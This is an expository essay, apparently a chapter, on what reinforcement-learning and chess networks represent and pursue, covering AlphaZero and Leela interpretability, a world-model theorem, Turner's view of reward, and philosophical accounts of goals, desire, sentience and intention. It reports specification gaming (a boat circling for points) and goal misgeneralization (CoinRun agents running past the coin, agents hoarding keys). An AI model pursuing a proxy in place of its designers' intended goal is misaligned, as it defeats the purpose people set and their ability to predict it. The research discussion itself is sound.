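AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search through possible continuations refines the choice. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether the network had nevertheless arrived at ideas that human players use. They took some from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written formulas for things like king safety, and programmed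 116 more themselves. For each idea, they trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer of the network and at many stages of its training.

The probes could recover many of the concepts at least in part, including whether the player is in check and whether the opponent threatens mate in one move. They did poorly on the raw board and the untrained network. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly around the same time.

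What AlphaZero learned only partly matches Stockfish's formulas. As it became stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's measure of threats better at first and then less well. In all 12 cases where the probe for Stockfish's overall score most overrated White's position, White could take Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may already have been taking the capture into account, which Stockfish's formula does not do. They also stress that their method finds correlations, not causes. The probes show that AlphaZero's network contains information about king safety, but not that the network uses this information to choose moves.

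Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't already have. They started from positions where AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another, and represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. If z⁺ stands for the activations along the better line and z⁻ for those along the worse one, they looked for the simplest v for which

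v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at each step, so that the better line always contains at least as much of the concept. They kept a direction only if another program learned to play such positions better from examples of it, and only if it captured something in AlphaZero's games that was missing from human ones.

Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, together with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards they were better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. In one example, AlphaZero pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage. Most players would continue attacking the black king with a rook.

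Teaching grandmasters something from a list of activations is impressive, though the study had only four players. The result shows that the directions pick out positions with something useful in common, but not that AlphaZero has the concept in the way the grandmasters do. The grandmasters saw positions and moves, and may have supplied the unifying idea themselves, as a biologist may learn a principle of engineering from a termite mound.

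### Looking ahead inside a chess network

Chess programs normally look ahead with a separate search that their programmers wrote. The network in Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero, plays strongly even with the search switched off. It could do this by recognising patterns, or it could have learned to look ahead within a single pass through its 15 layers.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chess network looks ahead, using about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on something it has computed about h4.

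The network keeps separate activations for each square, so the team could test squares one at a time. They ran the network on the real position and on a slightly altered one, copied a single square's activations from the altered run into the real one, and measured how much less likely the correct move became. In the tenth layer, copying the square of the player's move after next (h4 in the example) had an average effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential other square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

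The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the later square to the earlier one. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, had an effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could read the player's second move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

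This network learned to match the results of searches run by an earlier version, rather than learning directly from reward. That training may have led it to compress some of that search into its own layers. The puzzles were also unusually tactical, so the result does not show that the network looks ahead on every move.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh, counting both sides' moves. Cruz also studied positions with two continuations that were about equally good. Disrupting the square of a later move in one continuation often made the network more likely to start the other, as would be expected if it was weighing both. But Cruz could not rule out that these results reflect sophisticated pattern matching.

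A network can also look ahead successfully and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, skipped the later layers of the same network to see which move it would have played at each stage. In thousands of puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at some intermediate stage but not in its final output. About 46% of these "forgotten" puzzles ended in checkmate. Jenner's tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, so the looking ahead still worked. In 97% of cases, the part of the network that predicts the result of the game also rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network played.

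Most of the forgotten moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. They changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

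*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar mistake in a newer Leela network by breaking the network's whole computation into simpler parts. White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Some of the parts behind its choice corresponded to sensible considerations, such as the bishop that supports the queen and the rook that defends the pawn. The lower probability for the mating move seemed to come from giving too much weight to defence around a pawn on g2. From the game record alone, most people would conclude that the player hadn't seen the mate.

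### The world-model theorem

All these studies examine particular networks, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a general result in *General agents contain world models*. Roughly, any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design and however it learned.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that the agent can see which state it is in. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probability that an action leads to a given state never changes. The agent takes a goal and what has happened so far as inputs, and always responds to the same inputs with the same action. A goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The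 agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Someone who can see only how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, an agent might handle up to 101 sub-goals but succeed only half as often as it could (δ = 0.5). If the true probability is 0.5, the estimate will be within 0.1 of it. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or handles longer goals.

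The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70% of the time. Its goal is to press the button ten times, returning to the same spot after each press, and it can succeed either by having the door open at most r times or by having it open more than r times. The researchers set up the goal so that the robot's actions reveal which of these it is trying for.

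When r is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a perfect robot bets on "more". When r is 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot switches to "at most". Anyone who sees the switch happen at 7 can work out that the door opens on about 65% to 74% of presses. With 1,000 presses instead of ten, the range would shrink to about a tenth of a percentage point. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment. An imperfect robot may switch at slightly the wrong place, so the error also depends on δ.

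Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the recovery method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to cases with chance and incomplete information.

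The theorem doesn't cover an agent with one goal. Suppose that on the three squares, a move to the right works with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. If the only reward is at the far end, going right is best whether p is 0.9 or 0.2, so we can't infer p from the agent's policy. Adding the side exit worth 0.5 gives the agent one real choice, but its decision shows only whether p is above or below a single threshold. The proof needs a long series of such choices, and DQN has no input for presenting them. Richens and colleagues also proved that we can't recover anything about the probabilities from an agent that is perfect at one-step goals but has no ability at longer ones.

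A one-task agent doesn't need a model, but it may still have one. Every Sokoban level has a new layout, so a memorised route is useless on the next level. This may be why training on a single game was enough to give the DRC agent part of a model. The theorem also implies that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of the new aims Lake and colleagues imagined for *Frostbite* would have to contain a model of the game.

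Even when the theorem applies, it proves only that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, as Richens and colleagues point out. They make no claim about what the agent knows. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. Someone could calculate the model from the table's entries, but an agent using the table would just look up each action without using the model.

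### Whether a model is enough for understanding

The Sokoban agent does more than such a table. Its weights reflect the effects of pushes and walls, and it uses these facts to build routes on boards it has never seen. Bush and colleagues also found examples of it adjusting its plan when walls appeared or disappeared during a level. This is much better evidence than a high score that the agent understands a little about Sokoban.

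A critic can accept all of this and still deny that the agent comprehends anything, because the model serves only one purpose and the agent, like DQN, can't be given a new goal. Evidence from chess networks also supports this view. Leela's network can find a checkmate and still not play it, and *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that another network, which plays at grandmaster level without search, drops to near-amateur level when the pieces start in shuffled order.

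Further experiments could strengthen or weaken these reasons for calling the understanding narrow and unreliable. But no experiment of this kind could answer Searle's objection, because he could carry out these calculations by hand too. Someone who agrees with him will regard the path channels as a clever mechanism that only the researchers understand. For Dennett, comprehension is made of mechanisms like this one, which predicts what pushes do and uses the predictions to choose moves. On that view, the Sokoban agent has a small amount of comprehension, limited to boxes, walls and targets.

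## Whether a reward gives the agent a goal or a desire

The designer's wish, the quantity that the reward measures and the agent's own aim, if it has one, can all differ. The Sokoban agent's designers wanted the boxes on the targets and chose a reward to match, and the trained agent builds routes that take the boxes there. These facts don't settle whether the agent wants the boxes on the targets, or wants anything at all.

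Designers can misstate what they want when they turn it into a number, as happened with the boat that circled in the lagoon for points. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's ends with their beliefs about how to reach them. A designer who wants a chess program to win might add a small reward for capturing pieces, because captures usually help. The program then earns reward for captures even in games it loses.

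Training makes an agent good at earning its reward, which makes it harder to notice when the agent pursues something other than what the reward measures. A well-known principle of reinforcement learning can even make such a mismatch sound impossible.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which Taha quotes in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. Under it, the goal of winning at chess is the goal of collecting as many points for wins as possible.

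Some goals can't be expressed as a reward to maximize. Suppose a mountain guide likes money but would not accept even the smallest extra risk to a client's life for any fee. If a death subtracts a finite number of points, a large enough fee will outweigh a small enough risk, so no reward of this kind expresses the guide's priorities. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, therefore set out to specify exactly what goals must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the hypothesis among the assumptions that the field has treated too much like dogma.

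Even for goals that do fit, the hypothesis is only about how people can describe a goal. If it is true, a designer who wants an agent to win can express that goal as a reward, but an agent trained on the reward won't necessarily have the same goal.

### What the reward does during training

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that agents trained with reward usually won't come to want the reward itself. In ordinary model-free training, the learning rule uses the reward to change the weights, but the network never receives it as an input. Many Atari games display the score, but the network receives those digits only as part of the image.

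In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin concludes that a reward does not affect how the network processes the input that came before it. The reward slightly alters the network, which affects only how it processes later inputs. If someone disconnected the reward from a DQN with frozen weights, the DQN would play exactly as before.

Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", which is close to McDermott's advice about wishful names. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and moving an arm towards it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no evident reason to press it, because pressing would bring more updates and nothing in its training has made it seek them. Turner would say that a system optimises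 reward only if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one.

Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns its reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the maze, training also selects for reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

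Turner later noted that his essay is about PPO and similar methods. Reward plays a more direct part in the decisions of DQN, which estimates value, and ARROW, which predicts reward. According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner accepts that an agent that tried every action in every situation would find any source of reward, but he thinks no realistic agent could explore so thoroughly. His argument shows that an agent trained on a reward need not pursue it, so researchers have to change a particular agent's surroundings to find out what it does pursue.

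### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The team trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so memorising one route would not have helped. The agents became good at reaching the coin.

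The researchers then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agents still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right picked it up in 55.50%, by bumping into it by chance. The agent's small advantage may come from its skill at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

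The reward measured exactly what the researchers wanted, so it wasn't the problem here. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for something that doesn't earn the reward. They distinguish it from losing the ability to act sensibly, and they tested the distinction with the method for telling agents from devices. On a simulated grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability that paths leading straight to the goal's old location came from an agent, but only about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a familiar route.

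Small changes to the training levels gave a different result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the levels, agents were much more likely to go for it wherever it was. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough to change the result. The reward was the same throughout, 10 for the coin or its equivalent, yet agents trained on it pursued different things, so nobody could have told from the reward function alone what an agent would pursue.

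Armstrong and colleagues also built an agent that looked at 50 of the new levels, without receiving any reward there, and produced two guesses about what had earned the reward in training: getting the coin, or reaching the far end. An agent that pursued the average of the two picked up 65.42% of the coins. This rose to 71.70% after a person compared two pictures to choose the right guess and the agent trained further on it. The past rewards fitted both guesses, so the agent needed other information, in this case the person's choice, to settle which was right.

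### What the agent had been pursuing

During training, "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "go right" all required the same moves. To distinguish the last two, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it ran through and kept going right.

The network's second output, the critic, estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. On 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. The reward was for the coin and the policy went right, but in a typical run through the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the character stood just in front of the wall.

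"Go right and avoid whatever kills you" may be too simple to count as a goal, since it resembles a device's fixed reactions. The team's maze experiment is better evidence of a goal. A mouse trained to find cheese in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. A habit of moving up and right would have left the mouse stuck at the first dead end, because the route to a corner often leads away from it at first.

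Alternatively, the CoinRun agent may have been pursuing the coin all along and mistakenly believed it was at the end of the level. A wrong goal and a wrong belief can often explain the same behaviour. A wrong belief is implausible here, because the coin was on the screen and the critic's estimates didn't depend on it. The case of the *Pong* agent that followed its opponent's paddle is less clear. Delfosse and colleagues group it with the CoinRun agent, but one could equally say that it was trying to return the ball and had learned a bad way of finding it.

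In another experiment, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth seeking out. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, in the corner of the screen. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a similar pattern in levels with at most three chests within reach, where a fourth key is useless, and concludes that the agents retained enough skill to keep pursuing keys.

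| Agent | Designers wanted | Reward measured | Trained agent pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat in the lagoon | Finishing the race | Points for targets | Targets |
| CoinRun character | The coin | The coin | The right-hand side |
| Mouse in a maze | The cheese | The cheese | The top right corner |
| Key collector | Open chests | Open chests | Keys |

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities in what agents pursue outside their training. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had a single target, and the other 96 trained on one target and then another. Each training maze held only one object, so no reward had ever depended on a choice between two. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached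 first, for all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the colours and shapes were new to the agents.

If an agent's choices are consistent, it should be possible to give each object a score so that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

An object that scores one point more than another should then win about 73% of the time. Brown and Young worked out the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. Their predictions were right 89.73% of the time. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences about things the reward did not determine.

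Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but not always. A mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young also found that an agent's first target kept influencing its choices after it had trained on the second, even when the two targets shared neither colour nor shape. Two agents with the same current reward can therefore prefer different things because of what they trained on earlier.

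### Butlin's test for having a goal

In all these experiments, researchers infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, but Butlin looks at the agent's history. He begins with Dretske's idea that learning must connect an inner state to a response because of what the state indicates. He thinks this condition is too weak, because the image classifier AlexNet meets it without pursuing anything. In AlexNet, a pattern of activity comes to produce the answer "panda" because it occurs in response to pictures of pandas.

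Butlin adds that the learning must take account of what outputs lead to. On his view, a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning.
2. This process uses information about which inputs follow which outputs, and its function is to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

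The Q-learning agent on the three squares meets both conditions, since it learns to pass up the side exit for a larger reward later. If its designer had set γ to 0, the update would have used only the immediate reward from each move. The value of "right" on the first square would have stayed at 0, and the program would have kept taking the exit. That version would not be an agent by Butlin's test.

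| System | Agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | Its answers don't affect which picture comes next |
| Bandit program | Generally not | Its choices don't change the situation it faces |
| Planner with a ready-made map | No | It doesn't learn |
| Network that copies an agent | No | Its training ignores what the moves lead to |
| Reward-trained agent | Yes, by degrees | Learning explains more and more of its moves |
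| Frozen agent | Yes | Its moves still result from that learning |

A bandit program, named after the slot machine, has to find out which of several levers gives the highest average reward. It learns from reward and acts on what it has learned, but pulling one lever never makes a better one available. The copying network is a closer case, because its moves do affect what it can do later and are good moves for that reason. But that reason only explains why the original agent made them. The copy's training compared each output with a correct answer and would have worked the same way if the moves had no later effects.

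Butlin holds that all agents have goals and that nothing else does. A heart has a function, but only a whole system that interacts with its surroundings over time can have a goal. The goal of a reward-trained agent is to get more reward. On this account, the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin is failing at its goal, much as a weak heart fails to pump. Langosco and colleagues would describe the agent as competently pursuing a different goal.

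Both descriptions can be right, because Butlin's account supplies a standard for judging whether the agent did well. He says it isn't about having a goal in mind or about the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. The behavioural goal is more useful for predicting where the agent will run next, and it is closer to what people usually mean when they ask what something is trying to get.

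Because Butlin's account relies on history, it also faces the Swampman objection to Dretske's. The frozen maze agent and the network that copies it could have identical weights, yet only the frozen agent would have a goal. Butlin accepts this, and he also accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. He argues that judging systems by what happens inside them when they act would put DQN in the same class as AlexNet, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. Yet the two produce their outputs for very different reasons.

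That defence works for DQN but less well for networks that look ahead, such as Leela's. Butlin denies that a language model would be an agent if it looked ahead only to predict the next word better. By the same reasoning, Leela's network would have no goal on its own, because it learned by matching search results, while the Sokoban agent would have one, even though it does something similar inside. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin gives look-ahead more weight and allows that systems that search forward with a model may act for reasons. In his earlier paper, he grants Dretske's claim that agency requires learning but doesn't fully defend it. The claim is least convincing when two systems learned differently but now work in the same way.

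### Desire as representing a reward

A goal in this sense is much less than a desire, which people usually connect with feeling and caring. But the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire might apply to machines, because it defines desire through reward. As Haas explains it, to desire something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan explains that something is a reward for a system, in Schroeder's sense, if representing it tends to produce a learning signal, which adjusts how the system will act, perceive or think in future. In mammals, the release of dopamine serves as this signal.

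The theory competes with two more familiar ones, which define desire as a tendency to act or a tendency to feel pleasure. Tan argues against the first using Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that cannot move but still hope for sunshine and dread storms. Tan argues against the second using a 1991 study of heroin users in hospital. They pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine so small that they rated it worthless, but they wouldn't do so for salt water. They seem to have wanted something that gave them no pleasure.

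Whether DQN passes Schroeder's test depends on what we count as part of DQN. If DQN includes the code that reads the score and computes the error, then it desires points, because it registers a rise in the score and a learning signal follows, which is roughly what the theory requires.

If DQN is only the network, it fails. A unit in the network might represent the ball hitting a brick, but it doesn't produce the reward, which would arrive in the same way without it. Haas quotes the observation that animals, by contrast, receive no points from an outside source, so their brains have to work out how rewarding a taste or an embrace is.

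But the network does contribute to the learning signal, since its estimate of the next state's value can produce a positive error before the agent receives any points. Haas's rival theory allows for this. She holds that to desire something is to assign it reward or expected value, not necessarily consciously. Her theory covers means as well as ends, so it can explain why someone wants to grind coffee beans, whereas Schroeder's covers only things desired for their own sake.

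Tan applies Schroeder's theory to actor-critic agents, a family that includes the CoinRun agents, and concludes that they can plausibly have desires. CoinRun shows that it would be hard to say what those desires are. Under Schroeder's theory, the agent seems to desire the coin, since only the coin produced a reward. Under Haas's theory, it also desires the area near the wall, where the critic's estimate was highest. The agent ran right, past both the coin and that area, so only the older theory of desire as a tendency to act fits what it did.

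Another problem is that a frozen agent has no learning signal, so Schroeder's theory implies that DQN stops desiring points when its designers stop training it, even though it plays exactly as before. Learning and acting are harder to separate in people. Tan points out that severe Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells, can leave a patient unable to move at will. Schroeder built his theory for brains in which one system drives both learning and movement, and it is unclear how it applies to a machine that can keep acting after an engineer switches off its learning.

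A more general doubt is whether such a simple mechanism could amount to a desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man whose state of mind makes him turn on every radio he finds, although he sees nothing good in doing so. The state moves him to act, but he doesn't seem to want the radios on in any sense that gives him a reason. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides, reports that Butlin used this example in 2024 to argue that a state that steers behaviour is a desire only if it also takes part in practical reasoning and was acquired in a way that tends to make the agent's desires fit together. DQN has only one reward and no others for it to fit with, which makes it more like Quinn's man than like someone who wants to win.

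### Goals and staying alive

Some philosophers and biologists think all these accounts have the wrong starting point. In a 2009 paper on defining agency, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde took living things as their model. A bacterium constantly rebuilds its own body, and it keeps itself alive by swimming towards sugar. If it swims the wrong way for long enough, it dies. So sugar is good for the bacterium whether or not anyone has decided that it should be. The biologist Johannes Jaeger has similarly argued that organisms can set their own goals because they make and maintain themselves, while an algorithm gets its target from outside.

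On this view, a high score is good for DQN's designers but not for DQN, which goes on existing in the same way whether it wins or loses. The argument doesn't depend on how well the agent plays or what its network contains, so it would apply even to an agent with a perfect model of its game.

In his 2022 paper, Butlin set such approaches aside because he wanted an account that could apply outside biology. In his 2026 talk, he replies directly to a related claim, that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests needed for anything to feel good or bad to them. He points out that animals have good and bad experiences connected with events outside themselves, such as reproduction. He also holds that a system's experiences depend on what happens inside it, and a machine that isn't alive could copy the internal processes behind the animals' experiences.

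Reproduction is a good example because Pacific salmon die after they spawn, so spawning doesn't serve to keep the individual fish alive. A defender of the biological view could answer that a salmon can care about spawning only because it is already the kind of thing that has to keep itself alive. Butlin's last step also assumes what his opponents deny, since they think that what a process means to a system depends partly on what is at stake for that system. But they still need to explain why being at risk should create a goal. A robot that learned to recharge itself before its battery ran out would have something at stake. If they think it still has no goals because it doesn't build its own body, they should explain why building matters so much.

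### Whether a value estimate could feel good or bad

Butlin's talk is mainly about sentience, by which he means the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. He leaves aside whether AI systems are conscious and asks what else a state would need to be such an experience. The state must be about something present or imagined, such as an action, a situation or an object. It must also prompt a response that treats this thing as good or bad. Someone who touches a bruise and immediately stops is responding in this way. Turning left at a junction out of habit doesn't count, because it involves no judgment. More tentatively, Butlin suggests that the state should contribute to further thinking instead of directly producing an action.

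In ordinary training, the reward doesn't give the network an experience of this kind, because the reward arrives after the network has finished processing its input. One exception is algorithm distillation, in which a network receives past rewards along with past observations and actions, and can use them to choose what to do next.

AlphaGo does better on Butlin's conditions. One of its networks rates positions that might come up later in the game, and a low rating makes AlphaGo less likely to play the moves that lead there. The rating is a candidate for a good or bad experience because it concerns an imagined situation, counts for or against it, and feeds into a longer search. This holds even after AlphaGo's training ends, since the rating guides the search without any reward or learning.

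DQN's action values don't qualify in the same way. They come at the end of the evaluation process and lead directly to an action. Butlin compares them to feelings of motivation, and thinks being drawn to an action is not in itself pleasant or unpleasant. His case against DQN depends partly on the condition he is least sure of, so excluding DQN is less certain than the point about rewards.

Being a candidate is not enough for feeling, because AlphaGo's ratings would be pleasant or unpleasant only if they were also conscious. If they were, it would matter a great deal, since sentience, according to Butlin, is arguably sufficient and possibly necessary for moral status (having interests that count for their own sake). In that case, people concerned about the welfare of such systems would have to look at what happens when a trained agent evaluates its options, as well as at the rewards and penalties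 it received in training.

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that present agents already have a very small but nonzero ethical importance. If sentience comes in degrees, a simple agent may have a little of it. Someone who thinks a system is either conscious or not should still give some probability to its being conscious, since a probability of exactly zero is hard to justify. But a cautious person might also give a tiny probability to a thermostat's being conscious, so the argument provides no guidance on how to treat DQN differently from a thermostat.

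Moral status might not require consciousness. In *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that a system's life can go well or badly if it has desires that the world can satisfy or frustrate. They are writing about agents built on language models, but the same reasoning would make it morally important whether DQN desires points. If it does, and Schroeder is right about what desire is, each lost ball in training would slightly frustrate that desire, while a frozen copy could lose every game without harm to its interests.

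## Whether the agent intends what it does

Intending something is different from wanting it or foreseeing it. A man on a diet may want the cake in a shop window but not intend to buy it. Most actions also have effects that the person foresees but isn't aiming at.

Suppose an agent has learned to press a lever that opens a door to its reward and also rings a bell. Every press does both, so we can't tell from a record of the presses whether the agent presses to open the door, to ring the bell, or with no aim at all. Philosophers have several accounts of what would settle this question for a person.

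### Three accounts of intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from three uses of the word. A writer can intend to finish an article by the end of the month, type with the intention of writing its introduction, and type intentionally. The question about the lever concerns the second use, the intention with which an agent acts.

Elizabeth Anscombe gave an example that separates intending a result from foreseeing it. A man is paid to pump water into a house's cistern, and he keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. He knows it will poison the people inside, but he is pumping for the money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons them intentionally even though he doesn't intend to, so "intentionally" applies to more acts than "intend" does. Other behaviour only looks as if it has an aim. A marble dropped anywhere in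 a bowl rolls to the bottom, but it has no inner state that concerns the bottom.

For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it, where the question asks for the person's reason. A man pumping water can answer that he is moving his arm to work the pump, and working the pump to fill the cistern. If he replied that he hadn't noticed he was moving his arm, the question would not apply. Anscombe also compared the list a shopper uses to fill his basket with the list a detective following him makes of what he takes. An intention is like the shopper's list. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket.

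On Donald Davidson's early account, an action is intentional only if a desire and a belief together cause it. Someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes that flipping the switch will provide it. If this also alerts a burglar she didn't know about, she has alerted him unintentionally. The desire and belief must also cause the action in the right way. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he didn't let go intentionally.

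Michael Bratman thinks that intention requires more than desires and beliefs, because someone can strongly want to do something without being committed to it. On his account, an intention is a plan, usually an incomplete one. A woman who decides on Monday to visit her sister on Saturday may still have to work out which train to take, but she doesn't reconsider whether to go without a reason, and she avoids making plans that conflict with the visit.

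A one-task agent can't answer Anscombe's question in words. That alone doesn't rule out its having intentions, since Anscombe described a cat stalking a bird in the same terms as a person with an aim. Davidson, however, held that only creatures with language have beliefs, so on his view neither cats nor DQN have any.

### Intent without a model

Lawyers need a definition of intention that works without access to a person's thoughts. Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, holds that someone intends a result if she wants it, believes that her action may bring it about, and acts because of that want and belief. These conditions don't include language or long-term plans, so model-free agents are more likely to count as intending a result under this definition.

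Suppose a Q-learning agent has learned that pressing a lever has a higher value than any other action. Leaving aside whether it has desires, one could say that it wants the reward, that the high value is its belief that pressing may bring it, and that it presses because of that value.

The case for intention is weakest on belief. The stored number, like the values on the three squares, reflects only how much reward follows, so it can't be a belief that pressing opens the door. At most, the agent believes that pressing leads to reward, and on Duff's conditions it could intend to get the reward but not to open the door. Even calling this a belief is a stretch, because people can combine a belief with other beliefs to reach new conclusions, whereas the agent uses its number only to choose a move.

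Someone who thinks an agent can have intent without a model can reply that people do many things out of habit that we still say they intended. An experienced driver brakes at a red light without picturing a collision, but we would still say she meant to stop. If people can act with intent while reacting automatically, a machine that looks up its next action might too.

Psychologists have studied this kind of difference in animals. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung explains that an animal or machine under goal-directed control represents how good an outcome is and which actions lead to it, and uses both to decide what to do. Under habitual control, it stores only the value of the action. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe how researchers came to match goal-directed control with model-based reinforcement learning and habitual control with model-free reinforcement learning.

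A standard experiment distinguishes acting for a goal from acting out of habit. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make that food unappealing away from the lever, for example by making the rat ill after it eats. When the rat returns to the lever, it presses less if it had been pressing to get the food, even before it receives any more, whereas a rat with a long-established habit tends to keep pressing. The Q-learning agent would also keep pressing, until new presses lowered the value it had stored for that action.

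Human habits also usually serve some wider intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes this as a common reply to philosophers who think skilled, unthinking action needs no inner representations. The driver brakes automatically, but on a journey she decided to make. When a habit takes over from the intention, we stop saying the person intended the result. For example, someone who has recently moved and absent-mindedly drives to her old address didn't intend to go there. A Q-learning agent has habits but no wider intention for them to serve, so it is more like this second driver than the one who stops at the light.

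### Acting for reasons

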